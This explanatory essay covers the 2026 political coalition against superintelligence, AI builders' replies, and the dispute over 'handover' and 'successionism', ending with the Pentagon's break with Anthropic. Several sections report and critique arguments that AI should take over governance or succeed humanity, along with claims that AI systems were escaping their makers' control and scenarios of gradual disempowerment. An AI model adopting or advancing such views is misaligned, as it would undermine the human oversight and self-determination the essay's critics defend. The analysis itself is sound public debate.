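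In late November 2026, Axios asked Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, why so many people hate AI, and he answered "almost in biblical terms". Moore is a mainstream Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association and had just won re-election with 65% of the vote. In the first chapter of Genesis, God gives humanity dominion over the creatures of land, air and sea. "That dominion was given to humanity, not to robots, not to agents," Moore said, according to The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026). He concluded that people hate AI because they fear losing control.

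Bannon accuses the builders of seizing a role that belongs to God, while Moore worries that humans will give up a role God assigned to them. Moore's argument leaves more room for AI, because a person who controls a tool has not surrendered dominion. His state uses AI to enrol children for summer food benefits, and he asked for "human-led" guardrails rather than a ban. Axios' *Wes Moore to meet with AI execs on Mythos-era threat* (2026) reported in April that he was holding private talks with Altman and Dario Amodei. But in the November interview he blamed greed for the race, accused the White House of failing to act, and described the issue as "a question of man versus machine" rather than mainly one of competition with China.

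### The campaign groups

PauseAI, ControlAI and StopAI exist only to campaign on AI, unlike the politicians, unions and churches. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants an international pause on training the most powerful models. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. StopAI wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. One of its activists, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025. RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026) describes him sitting alone on a folding chair, beside a chalkboard with a demand that the company stop the race to general intelligence.

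The crowds have since grown, but they are still small. PauseAI's march in London on 21 November 2026 drew about 1,000 people according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), and hundreds according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026). Chris, a 33-year-old marcher, told Anadolu he knew it sounded crazy and like science fiction, but that experts were warning of superintelligence within a year or two. Two weeks later, hundreds of people followed giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to Downing Street. Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group that organised the march with Pull The Plug, wanted urgent regulation and a halt to data centre expansion. The first march was about superintelligence, which does not exist yet, while the second was mostly about data centres. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*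 found a similar mixture across Britain, where artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren have organised against the industry.

In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions launched a group called Irreplaceable in August 2026. It called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its partners included the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and the Women's March. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reprinted Evan Hubinger's estimate, Coxon's accusation and Amodei's call to slow down under the heading "In their own words", then added complaints about stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance. The organisers modelled their campaign on the one to freeze nuclear weapons, which brought about a million people to Central Park in 1982. Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, but KQED's *Freeze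 AI Now* (2026) counted only about two dozen outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

### The statement and the declaration

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, organised both broad alliances. On 22 October 2025 it published the call to prohibit superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The statement does not specify who would decide when either condition has been met.

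AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* on the first day. The statement's page later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories included Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; a papal adviser on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

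The signatories interpreted the statement in different ways. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects their comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", though much weaker models could do both. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstated the results of the institute's own poll, in which 5% supported unregulated development and 64% wanted to wait until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

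Tegmark then invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen reports that the guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in and found church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives and progressive organisers. The hosts deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the institute's previous set of principles. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran major corporations and were racing to satisfy shareholders before dealing with safety.

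*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out on 4 March. In the preamble, the institute contrasts a "race to replace" humans with AI that serves them, and warns of "an influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. Under the first of five headings, "Keeping Humans in Charge", the signatories repeat the October demand for a prohibition. They also call for off-switches and a rule against designing AI that can "autonomously self-improve". Read strictly, this rule would forbid recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere they oppose legal personhood for AI and government bailouts for AI companies, and want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

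Even the least popular item won the approval of 94% of attendees in New Orleans, though the organisers had chosen the guests. More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The list has since grown, but the additions include a travel website and a network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, and several names appear twice. The declaration's political weight comes from a few large unions and religious bodies, and from the range of individual signatories. Bannon and Rice signed again, and the other names include the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu.

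### What holds the alliance together and what divides it

The allies agree that humans should stay in control, and most distrust the men who run the technology companies. Weingarten wanted what she called a "key demanding coalition" because a teachers' union can't frighten lawmakers alone but might with other unions, churches and some of its usual opponents.

To keep everyone on board, the drafters left out much of what the allies disagree about. The declaration's preamble and principles never use the word "extinction". For PauseAI extinction is the main point, but some critics of the industry think talk of superintelligence benefits the companies. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes it as a story told by tech "prophets", in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. The principles are also vague about jobs. The signatories want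 AI's benefits "shared broadly" but don't explain how. Generous payments to people who lose their jobs might partly meet Sanders's condition that workers share in the gains, but they would do little to satisfy Hawley, who considers work itself a value worth preserving.

Religion divides the allies less than it might, since a believer and an atheist can both want humans in charge for different reasons. They find it harder to agree on the role of the state. Sanders wants a new federal department with power over the whole industry, while many conservatives fear that officials who control AI will end up controlling speech. David Sacks, one of the main architects of the White House's AI policy, appealed to that fear when he attacked a group called Humans First. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that he called the group "a censorship power play" half an hour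 into one of its first public meetings, in a New York church in March 2026.

Humans First was an attempt to turn the alliance into an organisation. Its organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the Sunrise Movement, and its most prominent conservative was Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) recounts that the group relaunched exactly a month after the meeting as "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. "The left and the right operate in completely different ways," Kremer said. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve powerful models before their release. In October Ornstein led Irreplaceable's rally outside OpenAI.

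Some Trump allies suspect that Humans First is astroturf, a well-funded campaign made to look grassroots. The group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, and its early money came from a foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who supports effective altruism. Kremer replied that the group had separated from the center before she joined and that she had taken no money from Moskovitz. The funding shows that AI safety organisations helped start the group, but not whether the conservatives who joined are sincere.

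The left-right alliance has therefore been much better at producing joint declarations than at working as an organisation, because people can sign a declaration without agreeing on a leader, a vocabulary or a president.

### An old quarrel with elites or a new cause?

The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026), defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". On this interpretation, people already resented the tech billionaires, and AI is the latest reason.

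There is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence on the right draws partly on older grievances against technology companies. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) reports that speakers on technology at earlier conferences mostly complained about censorship and economic concentration. Kremer's announcement explicitly linked the two, blaming "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump". A writer in The American Conservative thinks Hawley and others have seized on transhumanism, a fringe idea, because conservatives have lacked a defining enemy since communism.

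Much of the left's opposition also predates any fear of superintelligence. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the industry's plans would disenfranchise the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Jon Stokes, who interviewed Bannon for Blaze Media, thinks both sides talk about data centres' water use mainly to weaken the billionaires, since the centres directly consumed only about 0.04% of America's fresh water in 2023. But Stokes sells AI products, and many people who complain about the water use may believe it is a real problem.

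Resentment of billionaires does not explain the demand for a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2014, long before most people had a reason to dislike AI companies. Its allies include Richard Branson, a billionaire, and the chair of the commodities giant Louis Dreyfus, who are unlikely to be motivated by resentment of the rich. The prohibition would also apply to everyone. If a government took over the labs and shared out the profits, it would address much of the populist complaint, but PauseAI would be just as worried. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, PauseAI would no longer need to campaign, while the AI Now Institute would still have nearly all of its objections.

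The demand is therefore new, even though many of the organisations now making it had quarrelled with the same companies for years. Sanders, for example, denounced the "oligarchs" in March and again in September, but in between he moved from calling for a moratorium on data centres to calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence. His opinion of the billionaires had not changed, so it cannot explain why he asked for more. He said he did so because AI systems had started to escape their makers' control.

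## What AI builders reply, and what they believe

AI builders concede more than most people accused of endangering others. Evan Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Jacob Coxon more than he disagreed, and Tao Lin told the public to be angry with him. But they deny that this means they should stop. They usually argue that a careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer, and that only governments can slow everyone down.

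A few people in and around the industry go much further and favour handover or successionism. Handoverists want people to live on under the AI's rule and may be as horrified by extinction as anyone at PauseAI, though critics often treat the two views as one.

### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic describes its own existence as "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless of who builds it, safety-focused developers should be among the leaders. That position gives them strong models to study and a chance to set practices that rivals copy. They may also gain a lead, which would give them time to make the technology safe before anyone overtakes them.

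Delay also does harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years. Amodei gave this as a reason for his sense of urgency. Critics such as Jensen Huang had said that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie". The case for Anthropic doesn't depend on that view, only on the company being more careful than whoever would otherwise be in its place.

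The blogger Scott Alexander, who has a large following in Silicon Valley, defended a version of this argument in an essay called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which is roughly what Coxon did. Alexander supports a global pause but wants to keep a fallback he calls plan C, in which the good AI companies go as fast as they can and build dangerously powerful AI well before anyone else. They then work on making it safe, and release it only when a less careful rival is about to catch up.

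Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has admired Alexander since he was a teenager. But in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he argues that plan C is much the same as an openly domineering plan from an American tech entrepreneur. The reasoning behind both is that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we must get there first. From the outside, he has a point, because until the last step a company following plan C behaves exactly like one that simply wants to win, and the public has to trust that the last step will come.

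Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone should stop by default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says they need "a damn good reason" to carry on. He also objects that advancing the technology uses up the time left to prepare for it.

Some made-up numbers show why that second objection matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But suppose its arrival speeds everyone up and leaves less time for safety work, so that both risks rise by half, to 30% and 15%. The overall risk is then 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out, even though it is twice as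 careful as its rivals.

The industry's history suggests that the speed-up is real. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly to keep Google, which owned DeepMind, from controlling the technology alone. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more attention to safety. Both groups expected to be more responsible than the leading company, but each added a strong competitor to the race.

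Still, Anthropic may have some good influence on its rivals. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators much the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator. But the most useful thing a careful company could do is stop once its models become too dangerous, and in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

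### Waiting for governments

If Anthropic stopped training models tomorrow, its rivals would probably reach the same point before long, and its staff would lose their influence over what happened next. Many builders therefore say they want governments to act. In July, more than 1,200 lab employees asked for help with the tools for a slowdown. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

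Amodei has become more hopeful about slowing down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. Mowshowitz complained in *On the adolescence of technology* that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing. By September Amodei was asking for an agreed slowdown, and he has since published a sequel listing five elements he thinks AI legislation needs.

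Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to Barack Obama, is impatient with both the AI companies and the government. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) writes that the companies tell the public only the government can slow them down, while the government replies that the market will set the pace, and both point to the race with China. Some builders seem to feel trapped. Ruxandra Teslo told The New York Times that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

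The builders are right that no company can end the race by itself, but stopping might still achieve something. Coxon was one researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, and within about two days of his resignation US senators were talking about the risk. If the leading company stopped and explained why, the political effect would surely be larger, though nobody can know whether it would be enough. A company that relies on laws also has no excuse for weakening them, as the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of having done.

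Even a willing government would need to know what to order. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks humans could stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. He doesn't expect this to happen on the current path. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the proposal but points out that it would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce.

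### Government by a benevolent AI

Even if the builders made a superintelligence that really did want what was good for people, somebody would still have to decide who was in charge. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports the reasoning of people who would give the AI a good deal of authority. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. Likewise, they say, once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, insisting on human control would cause needless suffering.

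Alexander considered several arrangements of this kind in another essay, "Against Against Handover". Teslo believes Alexander prefers the fifth, titled "God", in which people who had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Alexander asks why they should not just prompt it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo had trouble finding concrete accounts of how a handover would work. Teslo considers the most detailed to be *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community.

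Alexander's argument applies only to a superintelligence that is known to be aligned. No one has such a system, and Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. A person can agree with Alexander about what to do with that kind of AI and still want the labs to stop today. Alexander himself supports a global pause, which is consistent with his essay on handover.

The comparison with cars also has a flaw. People agree on what counts as a crash, and someone in a driverless car still chooses where to go, but in politics people disagree about the goals. Even if a superintelligence knew exactly which policy would save the most lives, people would still differ over how much freedom to give up for it. Passengers can also get out of a car, while the handover that Alexander and Teslo discuss would be very hard to reverse.

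Jack Despain Zhou, who blogs as Tracing Woodgrains, thinks that no AI could deserve this authority even in principle. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes every person, society and AI as a coalition of wills competing for control. He concludes that there is no single human will for a machine to be aligned with, and that any permanent peace would leave permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Zhou says he is no expert and had mostly stayed out of the subject until his daughter was about to be born, when he wanted to put "I do not consent" on the record.

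A handoverist could reply that every human government creates losers too, and that a good AI might leave more room for disagreement than any state does now. But the losers of an election can try again, and most accept defeat partly for that reason.

Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but the only plan he considers better is not to build superintelligence. He has found the other alternatives either worse or too unstable to last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains where much of the instability would come from. Societies now serve people reasonably well because economies and states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines do those jobs better, organisations that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their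 wealth to influence the rules. Humans could lose control this way without anyone choosing it.

### A worthy successor

Elon Musk argued about AI with his friend Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google, at Musk's birthday celebration in the summer of 2015. Page looked forward to digital minds. Musk objected that they might destroy humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species much as a racist favours his own race. Musk has since given the quarrel as one of his reasons for starting OpenAI.

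The story comes from Musk and other guests, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that he thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. This account doesn't make clear whether Page expected humans to die out or to live alongside the machines, and he does not seem to have given his own version in public.

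Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm called Emerj, has tried to define what would make it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. He uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He does not think that just any powerful AI would meet this standard. In 2025 he hosted a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion.

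In "The Silicon Man", an essay in Arena magazine that Teslo quotes, Ginevra Lily Davis presents replacement as humanity's purpose. "Man evolved to mine the silicon," she writes, and humans exist as "an intermediary step". Musk now describes superintelligence spreading to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo takes this as a sign that Musk has come to accept the view he once fought. But Musk also says that people will be like pet Labradors to a superintelligence, which describes a different future, where humans lose control of their lives but survive.

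The philosophical argument for successionism starts from the claim, which many ethicists accept, that what matters morally about a mind is what it can feel, understand and care about, whether it runs on neurons or chips. Successionists add that future AIs might feel and understand far more than humans do, that every species eventually dies out, and that good parents are glad when their children surpass them. They conclude that people should also be glad of better successors.

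The first claim would give conscious AIs a right to decent treatment, but it would not take any rights away from humans. Someone who rejects speciesism has no more reason to let machines replace people than to let clever people replace dull ones. Parents who hope their children will surpass them do not expect the children to kill them. Besides, nobody can yet tell whether an AI is conscious, and if the successors were not, nobody would be left to enjoy what they built.

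A total utilitarian of the sort Dan Hendrycks fears can answer some of this by saying that enough happiness would outweigh even the loss of humanity. But that is a poor defence against the charge of betrayal. Builders who say they are careful, or that they need governments to act, claim to be on humanity's side. A successionist instead denies that anyone owes humanity that kind of loyalty, and so largely confirms what the accusers suspected.

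### The dispute of November 2026

The argument over handover became public on 22 October 2026, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, lectured at Harvard. He spoke about what he called the "silent consensus", the industry's widespread expectation that AI will surpass humans and take increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said "I despise the silent consensus" and that people agree on it "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

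Ball argued that believers in the consensus had overestimated how fast AI displaces people. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

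Other executives were making similar remarks without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at The New York Times' DealBook Summit he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions had told her that some employees agreed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. She also cited an old company slide, made public in litigation, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box" as a vision for a better world.

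The rest of Mills's evidence was Amodei's own words. In February he had told The New York Times that people will want to "turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human researchers. But Mills also quoted him as expecting people to want to "stay in charge" of many things, even where an AI would decide better.

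Amodei replied on X the same day. He wrote that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI, and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". Castro reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy, arguing that a central authority might decide things more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end. His examples of such tasks, listed in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought this kind of automation clearly desirable in many cases, but said it might make sense to slow or stop it where it threatened severe job losses or let AI build more powerful AI with too little supervision.

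He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. The complaint was reasonable, since OpenAI also builds increasingly autonomous agents. Mowshowitz suspects that "top AI executives" in the Axios story mostly meant OpenAI. But Amodei had commercial reasons of his own. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day he posted. Axios stood by its reporting.

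Some of the outrage was about the wording. Surrendering "some decision-making power" could, as Mowshowitz pointed out, mean letting a program decide how to fix a bug, while surrendering free will suggests something like slavery. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, had also disavowed the silent consensus, so the company's alignment researchers did not all agree.

People who had read a lot of Amodei's work disagreed about whether to believe his denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. He dated the slide to 2023 and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

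Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives Williams's view some support. In it he suggests a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offers this as one possibility, and adds that the AI's judgement could derive from human values. The passage makes it hard to believe that he has always found such arrangements unthinkable, but it is far from a plan.

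A bigger problem with the line Amodei drew is that a society could automate one task after another, each for a good reason, and end up with AI in charge although nobody had ever handed over the government. Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger, and Amodei's denial does not deal with most of it. An AI that runs a laboratory and gives its staff orders is both completing a task and governing the people who work there. His proposed limits on AI that builds AI would help with part of the problem.

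The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Lovely sees no way to reconcile a truly democratic approach with trying to build machines that replace people. "No one voted for this," Lovely writes. Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, but he and his competitors decided to build it before any such process began.

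### How many builders hold these views?

Surveys of AI researchers are the most systematic evidence, but the best-known one did not cover handover or successionism. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and about two-thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Most of those contacted did not reply, and the answers are now three years old.

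Even a perfect survey with those questions would measure what researchers expect, not what they would welcome. The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, the two outcomes that distinguish successionism from handover. A supporter of handover who looks forward to benevolent rule by AI might not count it as disempowerment.

Public statements can show that someone has expressed a view, but they are a bad guide to how many others share it. Few people are on record as successionists, and most of them do not run a frontier lab. Richard Sutton is an academic, Faggella and Davis write about AI, and Page's view reaches the public second-hand. Musk does run a lab, but his remarks are ambiguous. Amodei, Altman, Wang, Leike and Barak have all said that humans should stay in control. Those statements have some value, because staff and critics can hold the speakers to them. But most people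 dislike the idea of handing control to AI, so an executive who favoured it would have good reason to keep quiet.

The anonymous sources in the Axios report may have been free of that reticence. Their accounts are decent evidence that some people at Anthropic favour a handover, but poor evidence of how many do. This is because Mills describes the view as "common" in one place and as a consensus among "some employees" in another, and readers cannot tell who the sources were or what they wanted.

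Williams reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the view is even more prevalent inside the AI companies. This is the impression of one observant person who had recently moved to San Francisco, and it mainly covers the safety community, which includes many people who don't build AI and some who campaign against building it. Andrew Critch's guess that about 15% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction is also one person's impression. It concerns successionism rather than handover, so it would be a mistake to add the two numbers together or use one to check the other. Teslo has overheard people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better took its place, but doesn't think the position is common.

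Any of these estimates could also be wrong because it is easy to confuse expecting a handover with wanting one. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Someone counting handoverists might easily include the resigned lab employee whom Teslo met, although he did not want a handover. Alexander, by contrast, would welcome rule by a proven benevolent AI but would like the world to pause before building one. A useful survey would have to ask builders what they expect, what they want and what they are working towards, and let them answer anonymously.

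The evidence suggests that some people at the frontier labs want a handover and that many more are resigned to one. Successionists appear to be a small minority.

### How resignation can turn into approval

In a 2025 essay called "The Memetics of AI Successionism", Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested why successionism might spread among the people building AI. He treats ideologies as things that evolve, with people passing on the ones they find useful or comforting. AI builders think of themselves as good people doing important work, but they also have reason to think that the work may end in disaster. Quitting would relieve the discomfort of holding both beliefs, but they would lose their careers, their friends and a great deal of money.

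Successionism offers an easier way to relieve the discomfort of building a technology one fears. An engineer who feared that he was helping to end the world can believe instead that he is helping to create humanity's rightful heir. Kulveit expects such ideologies to form from ideas that are already popular, for example that humans are nothing special, that AIs deserve moral concern, and that nobody can stop progress. This doesn't require cynicism, only that people find one set of ideas easier to live with than another and repeat it to colleagues who have the same problem.

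Organisations face similar pressures. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", as writing that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle". But roon thought betting on the machines had been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the project, whatever their original goal.

Kulveit's account is a hypothesis about how ideas spread. It does not show that many builders have become successionists, and a comforting belief can also be true. The account also applies to many beliefs besides successionism. An engineer can get the same relief from believing that AI is harmless, that only a government could stop it, or that at least careful people are doing the work.

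## The view that slowing AI betrays the nation

AI builders often argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. American politicians usually have China in mind, which makes slowing down look disloyal as well as futile. On this view, the builders owe loyalty to the nation and betray it by holding the technology back.

### The case for staying ahead

The strongest version of the argument is that the first state to have a superintelligence might be able to dictate terms to all the others, if the system could break into any computer, design new weapons and outplan every general staff. If the United States stopped and China carried on, Americans would depend on Beijing's goodwill for their security and freedoms. Stopping would also not make them safer from the technology itself, because a superintelligence that escaped human control in China would be as dangerous to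 Americans as one that escaped in California.

Scott Bessent used a short version of this argument in September 2026 to rule out a pause. According to Axios, he said that "the Chinese won't pause" and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

The charge of betraying the nation is, in one respect, easier to support than the charge of betraying humanity. Citizens legally owe their country allegiance, and an elected government can claim to speak for its interests, while nobody holds a comparable office for humanity.

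Still, people can believe that America must stay ahead without thinking that those who disagree are disloyal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He warned that overreacting could weaken America's competitive edge. His complaint was that Washington was listening to "science fiction", which would make its officials gullible but not treacherous. (Huang also sells the chips that both countries want.)

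### Thiel's three questions

In July 2019 Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who had backed Donald Trump in 2016, came close to accusing Google of betraying the country. In the opening speech at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, he attacked the company for trying to get its search engine back into China while letting a Pentagon contract for its AI tools lapse. According to Free Malaysia Today (2019), he thought people should see the kind of AI that Google's sister company DeepMind was developing as a potential "military weapon", which would mean Google was withholding a weapon from its own country while seeking business in a rival one.

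The technology blogger John Gruber (2019) printed the key passage. In it, Thiel asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's "Manhattan Project for AI", and whether Google's senior managers believed that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated their own ranks. He then asked if that was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous decision" to work with China's military and not with America's, suggesting they might have reasoned that China would steal the technology anyway.

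Thiel never quite said that Google had committed treason, since he used the word "seemingly" and phrased the charge as a question. But in his last question he assumed that Google was working with the Chinese military, a far more serious charge than wanting to run a search engine in China. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask the questions "in a not excessively gentle manner", according to Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts*. Thiel was a director of Facebook, one of Google's main competitors.

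The US Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or giving its enemies aid and comfort, and the country was not at war with China. Thiel's use of the word could therefore only have been a moral judgement. He was objecting to whom Google was willing to help, not to slowing down AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already working for the American military when the Pentagon broke with it. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop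 those two as well.

It refused, and on 27 February Trump and Hegseth each announced the break online. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes both posts in full. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" whose selfishness was putting American lives at risk. Hegseth went further, accusing it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and "duplicity". He said it had placed "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and the Pentagon would move to "a better and more patriotic service". Neither man used the word "treason" or "traitor".

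In his best argument, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Émile Torres and Steve Bannon say much the same about superintelligence. It is reasonable to worry about a supplier having that power in wartime. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had expected the military to phone the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction.

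Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported every lawful national security use of AI apart from the two exceptions. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, also argued from the national interest, saying in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) that punishing the company "makes Americans less safe".

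Hegseth had the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk under a law that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of military systems. In August Lin struck down the designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. She pointed out that days before the break, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and that a day after he signed the designation, his under-secretary emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Officials who did this are unlikely to have thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

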